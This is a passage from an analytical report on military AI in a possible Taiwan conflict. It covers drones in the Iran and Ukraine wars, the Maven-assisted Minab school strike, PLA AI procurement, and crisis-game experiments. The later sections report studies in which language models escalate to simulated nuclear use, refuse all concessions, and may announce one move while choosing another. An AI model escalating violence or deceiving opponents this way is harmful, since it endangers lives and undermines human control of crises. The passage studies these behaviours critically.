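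American drones also attacked Iran's air defences. FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) examined more than 35 videos released by the US command and concluded that drones had helped destroy at least three radars, several missile launchers and two jamming systems. The drones were mostly large, reusable aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper, and they could fly deep into Iran because the United States had local control of the air. The United States still lost up to 11 drones, including one that a missile destroyed in its hangar.

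### The LUCAS in combat

The American weapon most relevant to a drone defence of Taiwan is the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), which American engineers copied from Iran's Shahed drone. Defense News (2026) reported that US forces first used it in combat on the opening day of the Iran war. It has a range of about 500 miles (800 km) and reportedly costs $55,000 or less, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander says ‘hundreds’ of U.S. drones are involved in Iran war* (2026). The Pentagon got it into service in 18 months, which shows that the United States can field a cheap weapon quickly when it starts with a proven design.

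It is much less clear how well the LUCAS works. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, called it "indispensable", according to the defence news site TWZ. But when his command used the drone again in April, a spokesman would not disclose how many were launched or what they hit. Iran's army claimed to have shot one down in October, and Iranian state media claimed another shootdown in July. The United States had not confirmed the October claim when DeCamp reported it in *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (2026).

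The US Army is developing plans to use this kind of drone against warships in the Pacific, as Trevithick and Altman describe in *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (2026). Pettyjohn and Campbell's raid calculation assumed that half of the working drones would get through and hit a ship, but Horowitz and Kahn write that defenders in Ukraine can often shoot down up to 80 per cent of drones like the Shahed. If only a fifth of the working drones hit a ship, 100 drones would disable about one ship instead of 2.5.

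At $55,000 each, those 100 drones would cost $5.5 million, still less than the roughly $9 million in Harpoon missiles needed to disable a ship under the original assumptions, so the drones remain a reasonable purchase. But warships might stop more than 80 per cent of the drones, and a drone that can hit a moving ship would probably need a better seeker and cost more.

The United States first used one-way sea drones in combat in July 2026, also against Iran. CNN's *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (2026) noted that the military did not give their type or number. Carl Schuster, the retired navy captain, thought the most suitable American model would be hard to stop but would cost over $2 million. A Harpoon missile costs less, so the drone would have to sink ships much more reliably to be better value.

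### AI targeting and the school in Minab

American commanders used the Maven Smart System, an AI program made by the technology company Palantir, to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons, as Klare describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). At the time, Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude. Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. That is impressively fast, but the number doesn't show how many of those targets human planners would have found anyway, or whether hitting them shortened the war.

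On the same day, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The building had once belonged to the military base next door. The New York Times (2026) described preliminary findings that American officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated intelligence. An intelligence analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database.

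Accounts conflict on AI's part in the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. In July, CNN's sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. These warnings were built into the targeting platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

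In September, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV relayed an American report that Pentagon investigators partly blamed over-reliance on AI for the attack on an Iranian primary school. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. As of October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

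The accounts could all be partly right. People may have ignored some warnings and trusted the software to give others. In either case, a faster system makes bad data more dangerous. If 1 per cent of targets are wrong, raising approvals from 100 a day to 1,000 raises the number of mistakes from one a day to ten. Better software could also reduce the error rate. The American command has since added AI checks on its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

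Most targets in the Taiwan Strait would be ships, and years-old records can't be used to target a moving ship. Strikes on mainland China would bring back the Minab problem of outdated target records, in a war with a nuclear power.

### Applying the lessons to Taiwan

The distances in a war over Taiwan would favor Taiwan's drones over American ones. Ukraine's "mid-strike" drones attack targets 30 to 300 km beyond the front. Drones with that range could reach much of the strait from Taiwan. American crews would have to launch the LUCAS drone from Taiwan, nearby Japanese islands or ships. They test-launched one from a navy ship in late 2025, according to DefenseScoop. CNAS suggested that the United States consider storing shorter-range drones on Taiwan before a war, but warned of the political risk.

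Rough seas would probably hinder both sides. Waves can slow or swamp a drone boat, so drone boats may be less effective in the Taiwan Strait in bad weather than they were in the Black Sea. But landing craft also need fairly calm water, so China would probably choose a calm season to invade. The weather would matter more in a blockade that lasted through the winter.

Ukraine's record is less useful for predicting combat far from shore, where the targets are larger. An FPV drone that kills soldiers or disables a truck carries too little explosive to stop a large warship. The Hellscape plan uses such drones only against landing craft and troops close to shore. Most of the announced targets in Iran were fixed sites such as airfields and command posts, so the war there is weak evidence about hitting moving ships.

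Resupply is Taiwan's biggest disadvantage. Ukraine can replace the drones it loses because its factories keep making them and parts arrive overland. It made 4 million drones in 2025, or about 11,000 a day. At that rate, Ukraine makes as many in about 16 days as Taiwan's government hopes to make in a year by 2028. An island under attack would have to fight mainly with what it had stored, and would find it much harder to redesign its drones every few weeks. This strengthens the case for buying drones before a war, but it also means Taiwan cannot copy what Ukraine does best, which is replacing and redesigning drones while it fights.

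Neither Russia nor Ukraine has won control of the air. The United States had enough control of the air over Iran to hunt missile launchers with Reaper drones, but Reapers would be much more vulnerable near China. Iran kept launching drones under heavy bombing, so Taiwan's launch crews might also survive Chinese air attacks. But Iran is about 45 times the size of Taiwan and has far more places to hide launch crews.

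China could probably jam drones at least as well as Russia does. This strengthens the case for autonomy but weakens the case for very cheap drones, because seekers and protection against jamming cost money. Taiwan would need drones with enough AI to be useful after they lose contact with their operators, but cheap enough to buy by the thousands.

The last difference is who is attacking. Zagorodnyuk thinks drones currently favour defence, because they can spot and strike moving forces. That would help Taiwan against a landing. But Russia and Iran have also used drones to attack cities and bases and exhaust their air defences, and China could do the same to Taiwan. Taiwan makes fewer than 100 of its Tien Kung III interceptors a year, according to Biedrzycki. If it fired one at each drone, it would use up about seven years of production to stop as many drones as Iran aimed at the Emirates in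 three days.

Pettyjohn called drones an evolution in 2024, but in *Countering the Swarm* (2026), Pettyjohn and Campbell warn that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm American forces and that the United States "could lose a war over Taiwan". They recommend better defences against drones and more realistic testing. The wars in Ukraine and Iran support that advice at least as strongly as they support buying more attack drones.

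## Chinese military writing and purchases as evidence of competition

The fourth premise is that China is building military AI and would gain if the United States held back. The PLA publicly advertises thousands of purchases, so Chinese documents are good evidence of what it wants. The best clue to what the PLA would do if the United States slowed down is whether its purchases have followed American moves or would probably have happened anyway.

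### What each kind of source can show

PLA officers and researchers debate future wars in professional journals, some of which circulate only inside the armed forces. The journals are the best guide to how Chinese planners think, but each article gives its authors' opinion and may never have influenced a plan.

In September 2025 the PLA's official newspaper ran an article by Chai Shan, a military writer, who called the future of air warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized". A US Air Force think tank translated the article and described it as having "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The Washington Times (2026) presented it as an "internal" military report, although it had appeared in a public newspaper. Official newspapers print the approved line, so articles like this are evidence of what the party wants officers to believe, but not of whether the technology works.

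Procurement notices are stronger evidence than military writing because a unit that publishes one usually means to spend money. But they leave out secret purchases, and outsiders can't always check them. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, reported dozens of documents over six months in which the PLA sought tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters could not verify all of those tenders, according to the Taipei Times.

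At a parade in September 2025, Beijing displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The display proves that China has built at least one of each, or a convincing model, but not that the drones can find a target.

The Pentagon's annual China report can draw on intelligence that outside researchers don't have, but readers have to take much of it on trust. A 2023 article in Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, quoted the Pentagon on China's work on drone swarms and complained that the Pentagon seldom reveals its sources for such claims. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far ahead or behind China is.

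### Intelligentized warfare and the war the PLA expects

Chinese leaders describe military modernisation as a move from mechanization (machines) to informatization (networks and data) and then to intelligentization (AI and other new technologies). The PLA calls war shaped by AI "intelligentized warfare". According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the PLA is working on the last two stages at the same time. It wants to gather huge amounts of data and use AI to make decisions faster and strike more precisely.

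PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element of war. Under "system destruction warfare", the PLA would try to paralyse an enemy by hitting its communications, sensors and command posts. Under "multi-domain precision warfare", AI would help the PLA find the weak points to hit. Target-finding and decision-support software is central to this doctrine, whereas the American case for military AI based on a war in the Taiwan Strait is mostly about autonomous weapons. The two countries could therefore be buying rather different things under the name "military AI".

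PLA writers also have their own Taiwan scenario, and the United States is in it. Wuthnow (2025), in *Taming the Hegemon*, a study based on internal PLA writings, found that PLA analysts assume American forces will intervene and may strike the mainland. They have assumed this for decades, even while Chinese observers increasingly saw American power as declining. Wuthnow describes four ways in which a country in China's position could deal with intervention:

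- attack the intervening forces directly
- frighten the other country's leaders out of intervening, using nuclear, conventional, space, cyber and psychological pressure
- win before the intervener can mobilise
- create buffers, for example by pressing American allies to deny the use of their bases

PLA writers prefer the first two because they consider them the most decisive. They doubt that China could win by surprise, since the United States would probably have warning and could respond quickly. They also doubt that pressure on allies would reliably keep American forces out. PLA planners therefore don't seem to count on Japan closing its bases, which greatly helped China in the CSIS invasion game.

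Wuthnow concludes that a firmer American promise to defend Taiwan would do little to deter China, because the PLA already expects the United States to intervene and Xi seems to expect it too. The same reasoning applies, with less certainty, to military AI. The PLA has prepared for American intervention for decades and would probably continue if the Pentagon bought fewer drones. But militaries ordinarily plan for the worst case, so these preparations do not mean that the PLA wants a war.

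Other PLA authors study American methods in detail. *Research on Integrated Defense Against Precision Strikes by the Powerful Enemy* (Zhang, Sun and Hu, 2026) examines more than a dozen American-led conflicts for patterns in how the United States attacks. ("Powerful enemy" is a common PLA euphemism for the United States.) *The U.S. Marine Corps Concept for ‘Stand-In Forces’* (Yue, Wang and Li, 2026) analyses an American plan for small units that would fight within reach of Chinese weapons, and proposes a response.

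*Autonomous Battlefield* (Cheung and McReynolds, 2025) reports that when the PLA simulated a war in the strait, its attacking forces relied heavily on drones in phased operations that ended with precision airdrops to support a landing.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

The most detailed studies of PLA purchasing come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes PLA requests for language models developed by DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. Other requests were for DeepSeek-based control of groups of uncrewed vehicles, and for a cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack".

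McFaul and Bresnick also found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States restricts. Sixteen chips are enough to run the medium-sized models the laboratory named, but far too few to train a leading one. McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter export controls, and they published just before a congressional committee was due to discuss them. They concede that they can't tell how many American chips the PLA uses, and that many notices require Chinese technology.

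Chinese military researchers are also training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This is a reason to guard chips and models more carefully, but it has little bearing on how many autonomous weapons the Pentagon should buy.

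For their February 2026 study, Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They identified the requests with keywords and an OpenAI language model, then read a large subset themselves. Their criteria were broad enough to include virtual reality, data storage and factory robots. They found no requests for major weapons. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting.

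Many of the PLA's requests were for software to track ships, pick out submarines from sonar recordings and predict the water temperatures that affect sonar. Other units wanted to work out satellites' orbits, recognise people wearing masks and produce deepfakes. One wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (320 km). Probasco and colleagues think the requests emphasise countering American strengths, particularly submarines and satellites.

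Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study, so the largest published sample has little information on the weapons that matter most in the strait. They didn't count requests by type, because many were too vague to classify. They also couldn't establish whether any request produced a working system. Other researchers would struggle to check the study, because the notices are no longer online and it doesn't cite them individually.

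An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutes tied to the defence sector were eleven of the top fifteen winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. China's civilian technology industry is evidently selling to the PLA, although some of these firms may have undisclosed state ties.

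The 2,090 contracts with a published value were small, totalling $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. If China spent $300 billion a year on its armed forces, that total would be less than 0.1 per cent of two years' spending. Secret contracts are probably much larger, so these figures don't capture China's total effort, but the public contracts look more like many trials than a crash programme.

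### Doubts about data, networks and officers

Some of the PLA's interest in AI comes from a lack of confidence in its own people. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. But an officer with poor judgement is also less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

Chinese specialists also see technical problems. CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare and found experts less confident than China's leaders. The experts worry about the quality of the PLA's data, the security of its networks and how far commanders can trust AI. Some may be exaggerating the problems to win money for solving them, but American observers have noticed similar weaknesses.

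For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military operators from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and other countries who had dealt with the PLA directly. They conclude that the PLA could struggle to find and hit targets it had not planned for, which its AI purchases are supposed to help it do. They also describe falsified training certificates, maintenance records and evaluations. If PLA developers train software on such records, it will classify faulty equipment as working.

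The PLA divides command between a military officer and a political commissar, which strengthens party control but could slow decisions in combat. AI complicates command further. Lim (2026) writes in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the PLA's newspaper has promised for years that machines will not replace commanders, a promise it "may no longer be able to keep."

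### What the purges imply for readiness

Xi has meanwhile been replacing many of the commanders. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) made the first systematic count of the purges in *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*. According to their totals, as quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), 36 generals and lieutenant generals have been officially purged since 2022, or 101 including suspected cases. CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* reports that by February 2026 only one of the six generals named to the Central Military Commission in 2022 remained, and that he had spent his career in discipline and personnel.

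The purges would hurt an invasion most, because it requires many units to work together under experienced commanders. An article in War on the Rocks argues that vetting replacements will take time and could delay readiness for a full-scale war, but that the PLA could still hold large drills and perhaps impose a limited quarantine. John Culver of the Brookings Institution, quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station, likewise thinks China has many ways to punish Taiwan that don't need "highly coherent command coordination". The purges therefore leave China better able to apply this kind of pressure than to invade, and American autonomous weapons would help least against such pressure.

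Wuthnow argues in a chapter for Lin and colleagues that the short-term disruption could eventually produce a stronger PLA. That depends on whom Xi promotes, and Jones and colleagues think he may be choosing loyalty over skill.

### Chinese reactions to Hellscape and Replicator

American officials publicly introduced both Hellscape and Replicator in August 2023, so Chinese responses to them are the most direct evidence of how the PLA sees American military AI. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton 2026), a study for the US Naval War College, found a large gap between what Chinese officials said and what Chinese specialists wrote.

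A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that Americans who advocated Hellscape "should prepare to burn in hell" and called them "extremely psychotic". China's leading military media outlet described the United States as a "paper tiger" that was neither able nor willing to defend Taiwan, and predicted that Taiwan's defenders would all be dead before American help arrived. This objection applies to drones brought in from outside Taiwan, and it is one reason Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to have its own.

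Many Chinese military experts took the plans more seriously. They accepted the basic idea of using cheap drones in large numbers and saw it as one of the keys to future war. Some also read Hellscape as an American ploy to make China spend money reacting to US plans and to weaken its resolve to use force against Taiwan.

Easton reports that Chinese experts proposed several countermeasures, including laser weapons on ships. A laser needs no interceptors, so while it had power and clear weather, it could defeat a plan to exhaust the fleet's defences with waves of drones. The experts also suggested better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply lines. Such attacks would hurt an American drone force more than a Taiwanese one that had stored its weapons on the island.

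Easton concludes that China's leaders probably find the plans worrying but doubt that the United States has made them work. The insults are weak evidence of worry, because a spokesman would denounce any plan to sink a Chinese fleet, whether or not it worried him. The specialists' writing is better evidence, although some of them work in the defence industry and may hope to sell the lasers. If Easton is right about the doubts, announcing more drone programmes will add little to deterrence until China can see that the drones work.

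### Beijing's stated position

China presents itself as the side that wants restraint. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged major powers to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage. It has also supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that cannot be switched off. Few armies want such a weapon, and the ban would not cover the drones in the Hellscape plan or most of what the PLA has tried to buy.

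Similarly, Beijing says it opposes an arms race in space, but PLA units have requested software to detect and track satellites. Probasco and colleagues treat these requests as support for warnings about China's offensive ambitions, but they note that the Chinese word for "target" in the requests can also mean an object to be observed.

Beijing also calls American war scenarios pretexts for military spending, as it did the day after Admiral Davidson's testimony in 2021. Americans who want bigger budgets certainly use the scenarios, but they didn't invent them to get the money, since the PLA's own planners are preparing for the same war with the United States.

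### What would show a race

If the two countries are racing, each should respond to the other's moves soon afterwards, with purchases suited to those moves. Suppose PLA orders for shipborne lasers rose by 60 per cent in the two years after August 2023, while orders for AI unrelated to drones rose by 20 per cent. The difference would suggest that the PLA was reacting to Hellscape, especially if both kinds of order had previously grown at the same rate. If they had instead risen at similar rates after August 2023, general modernisation would be the better explanation.

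None of the CSET studies contains such a count. McFaul and colleagues found 1,039 contract awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent (they give it as 16). But some of their data for the first four months of 2023 are missing, so they have little from before Replicator for comparison. The rise could be a response to the programme or could continue an older trend.

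Other evidence on timing favours the older trend. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) reports that the PLA has discussed using AI to coordinate dozens of drones from a single command post since at least 2020. In 2021, two years before Replicator, the PLA identified swarms as an area where it could overtake the United States. The 2023 Common Dreams article predicted that Replicator would ignite a new arms race with China and Russia. Replicator may have sped up China's work on this technology, but it can't have started it.

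The war in Ukraine makes American influence even harder to isolate. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA turns lessons from that war into training, purchases and new units. *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (The Star, 2026) calls this the most systematic effort of any outside power, though China can learn only so much from a war it isn't fighting. *Quelles sont les leçons de la guerre en Ukraine* (Bloj, 2026) reports that the PLA regards the war as a "transitional phase" before the large-scale use of AI and swarms. A Chinese order for drones in 2024 might therefore be a response to Ukraine, to Replicator or to neither. The Pentagon is studying the same war, so the two forces could end up with similar weapons without copying each other.

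The kinds of things the PLA wants are better evidence of reaction. It is trying to detect American submarines because they are hard to find, and Jones and colleagues call undersea warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel". But these submarines have been a problem for China for a long time, so the PLA is responding to an old American strength and not to the recent build-up in AI. The proposed answers to Hellscape and to the Marines' plan do respond to recent American ideas, but they are proposals, and nobody has shown that they led the PLA to buy the lasers.

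The reaction is easier to document on the American side. Hicks openly justified Replicator as an answer to China's greater numbers. Probasco and colleagues cite the PLA's short deadlines as a reason for the Pentagon to buy faster. Jones and colleagues want more cheap underwater drones to exploit China's weakness against submarines. If the Pentagon buys them, the PLA will have a new reason to buy the detection software it already wants.

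The evidence shows both parallel modernisation and reaction to the other side, but modernisation probably explains more of China's behaviour. China would therefore probably keep building military AI if the United States stopped on its own, which supports part of the case for competition. The evidence doesn't show whether Beijing would accept limits that applied to both countries, or how much China would gain from a unilateral US stop. That gain depends on whether the systems work and whether the PLA's officers can use them.

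Most of the reactions Easton describes are ways to defeat American drones rather than plans to match them. Advocates of a build-up should therefore expect any given drone to lose some of its value as China develops defences against it. Announcing a programme years before the weapons arrive makes this worse, because it gives the PLA time to prepare.

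## Crisis-game experiments on AI and escalation

The fifth premise is that building military AI faster makes war less likely. A build-up could deter China by convincing it that an attack would fail, but it could also make war more likely by making a crisis harder to control. No two great powers with large autonomous forces have yet faced each other in a crisis, so researchers test how people or language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, respond to invented ones.

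Like the wargames, these experiments begin once a crisis is under way, so they cannot show how often a build-up prevents one. They can test only whether AI makes a crisis harder to control. If a build-up cut the chance of a crisis over Taiwan from 20 to 15 per cent but raised the chance of a crisis turning into war from 25 to 35 per cent, the overall chance of war would rise from 5 to 5.25 per cent.

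People who cite the experiments also tend to mix up three questions: whether fast autonomous forces leave leaders too little time to decide, whether advice from AI changes what people decide, and whether AI models escalate when they make the decisions themselves.

### People in command of autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which people commanded AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to signal resolve. Switching a fleet to automatic fire could warn an opponent that no human would hold the fleet back, but only if the opponent could detect the change.

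Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. That weakens the case for stationing drones near Taiwan to show American commitment, because sinking a drone kills no Americans and gives a president less reason to go to war. It matters less for the Hellscape plan, which is meant to deter China by threatening to sink its landing fleet. Using drones could also calm a crisis, since a president who has lost only drones is under less pressure to retaliate.

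RAND called the work exploratory and recommended playing more scenarios. One game can show that fast machines might cause unintended escalation, but not how often they would, or whether the same players would have done better with crewed ships.

Breaking Defense (2024) described a later exercise, set in 2030, in which the United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines in the South China Sea, and American and Chinese forces both deploy large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. A retired American submarine commander and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed the exercise so that experts could try out possible agreements on such weapons, so it did little to test the weapons themselves.

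Randomised games come closer to a test. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a set of crisis games from 2023 in which the level of AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategies. This is mildly reassuring about how people respond to a rival's AI in general. It is weaker evidence about the effects of speed, because players who discuss each move around a table have time to think even if the AI systems in the scenario act quickly.

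How much a weapon shortens the time to decide also depends on how it is used. The long-range drones in the Hellscape plan would take off after China had begun an invasion, when leaders would already have made the main decision. A ship's automatic defences are more dangerous in this respect because they may be switched on in peacetime, when the two sides are sailing close together.

### Experts in a Taiwan Strait crisis

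In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and presented them with a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait, set in 2026. Each team played senior American officials advising the president.

In the scenario, Washington promises Taiwan a large arms package, China rehearses an invasion, and an American carrier group sails to the area. Chinese militia boats crowd the American ships, and militiamen fire at a helicopter, with no reported damage. The carrier group has a new AI defence system that connects the weapons on all its ships. The system can choose targets and wait for a person to approve each shot, or it can fire on its own, which makes it 25 to 30 per cent more effective. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation.

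In the first move, the teams recommended rules for opening fire. The options ranged from holding fire at all costs to letting the AI choose targets and shoot. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied how accurately the system had judged threats in tests (70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent) and whether the crew had basic or thorough training.

In the second move, the president had switched the system on, regardless of what the team recommended. A destroyer fired on militia boats, causing heavy Chinese casualties. Some teams heard that China had responded by claiming the seas around Taiwan as its internal waters, and that Xi had secretly said the time was ripe for unification. Others heard that China had protested and announced exercises, but had pulled its boats back and called for calm. The teams then chose from 14 kinds of response, including diplomacy, cyber operations and attack.

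China's behaviour affected the experts' choices, but the AI's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This is surprising because the less accurate system could misjudge up to three threats in ten. The experts may have paid little attention to the test results, but the sample was also small. If half the teams saw each version, the experiment would probably have missed a difference between 50 per cent of teams letting the less accurate AI fire and 70 per cent letting the more accurate one fire.

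The design also can't show whether the AI made the crisis more dangerous, because every team had the system and faced the same accident. Testing this would require a comparison group in which a sailor caused the same deaths. Nobody played China, so the experiment couldn't test whether the AI would deter China.

Lamparth and colleagues then had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams of players in the same crisis. Each model played 80 games in the main comparison. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The more capable models resembled the experts less on this measure. The 48 expert teams are too few to rule out moderate differences on the actions that matched.

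In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI pick targets, as long as a person approved each shot. GPT-3.5 behaved more dangerously. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to its instructions, it recommended firing on nearby Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

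The simulated discussions were also poor. The officials made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every official as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change any model's choices, though a human team of pacifists would presumably have played differently.

Lamparth and colleagues' measure of aggressiveness counts 12 of the 14 responses in the second move as aggressive, including gathering intelligence and preserving the status quo. Only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalation, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a team wanted a war. They acknowledge that the labels are subjective and use them only to compare players with each other, which is reasonable.

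### Advice from a machine

The experts in this experiment did not interact with the models, so it doesn't show what officials would do with a model's advice. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg 2022) noted that relatively little research had explored whether and how AI affects military decisions. A direct test would give teams the same recommendation, tell some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a staff officer, and include a control group that received no advice.

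The effect of biased advice depends on how often people follow it. Suppose officials would choose to escalate in 40 per cent of crises on their own, while a model recommends it in 60 per cent. If they adopted the model's recommendation, whatever it was, in a quarter of crises and otherwise decided as before, they would escalate in 45 per cent. If they always adopted it, they would escalate in 60 per cent. A model's own play therefore indicates only how bad its influence could be.

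People sometimes defer to a machine even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. They can also ignore a correct warning. Both mistakes may have contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, so an experiment on advice should look for both.

### Models in charge of nuclear powers

Much of the public concern about AI and escalation comes from games in which models make all the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, with the same model controlling all eight in each game. The models could choose from 27 actions, including trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes.

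All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested showed some escalation. Most escalated even when the game began without a conflict, and they tended to get into arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers reported GPT-4-Base's results separately because it lacked the training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions and avoid harm. They also warned that the results probably depended on the wording of the prompts. Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues found the same year that models gave inconsistent answers to the same crisis, which makes a single game with a model even less informative.

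Those models are now long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) tested three newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

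In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited strike on military targets. In 16, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one aimed at cities. The table shows how often each model reached or exceeded each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
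| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading on its own because the game included random accidents, which could make a nuclear-level move one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of an accident, while Gemini reached it once, by choice. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

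The 95 per cent figure has also caused confusion. The King's College London press release *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used it for nuclear threats. Payne's paper gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats and also as the share with tactical nuclear use.

The figure for nuclear use may be somewhat too high. Payne counts every move at or above the level of a tactical strike, but two of the higher levels are only threats against cities, so a model that went straight to such a threat would be counted as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne reports that models made strategic threats three times without the full consequences of nuclear war, which the rules allowed only after someone had used a weapon. If those were three separate games and nobody used a weapon later, the true share would be 17 of 21, or 81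 per cent. That is still very high and well above the rate among human players in the CSIS and MIT game, though the two set-ups are too different for a fair comparison.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. In games without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in one of six and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level in all eight and won six. Payne interprets this as evidence that safety training makes a model reluctant to escalate but doesn't prevent it from doing so. For testers, this means a model that looks restrained in one kind of crisis may not be in another.

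But the deadlines came with different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. The deadlines also don't test what happens when leaders have too little time to think. A model that knows the game will end on turn 15 has just as long to consider each move, but fewer turns to recover. Its situation is more like that of a leader who thinks an opportunity is closing than that of an officer with 30 seconds to identify a missile.

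### Did the game make them do it?

The most serious objection to Payne's tournament is that its rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more severe action generally gained territory, in proportion to the difference in severity. A side won the game if its lead grew large enough. Nuclear weapons reduced both sides' forces, but a country could use them and still win, and civilian deaths did not lower its score. A model would often have had to escalate to play well.

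The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the briefing said the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the end of the country's independence, and the briefing said "all options must be considered". Other briefings warned that backing down would lose the country its allies or invite challenges around the world. No model offered a concession, which is not very surprising given these briefings.

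*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about the scoring and the accidents. It adds that the models stopped short of attacking population centres in over 95 per cent of games, a reassuring figure from the same small tournament that produced an alarming 95 per cent. The post's figure is correct if the two accidental cases don't count, since only one of the 21 games had a deliberate attack of this kind.

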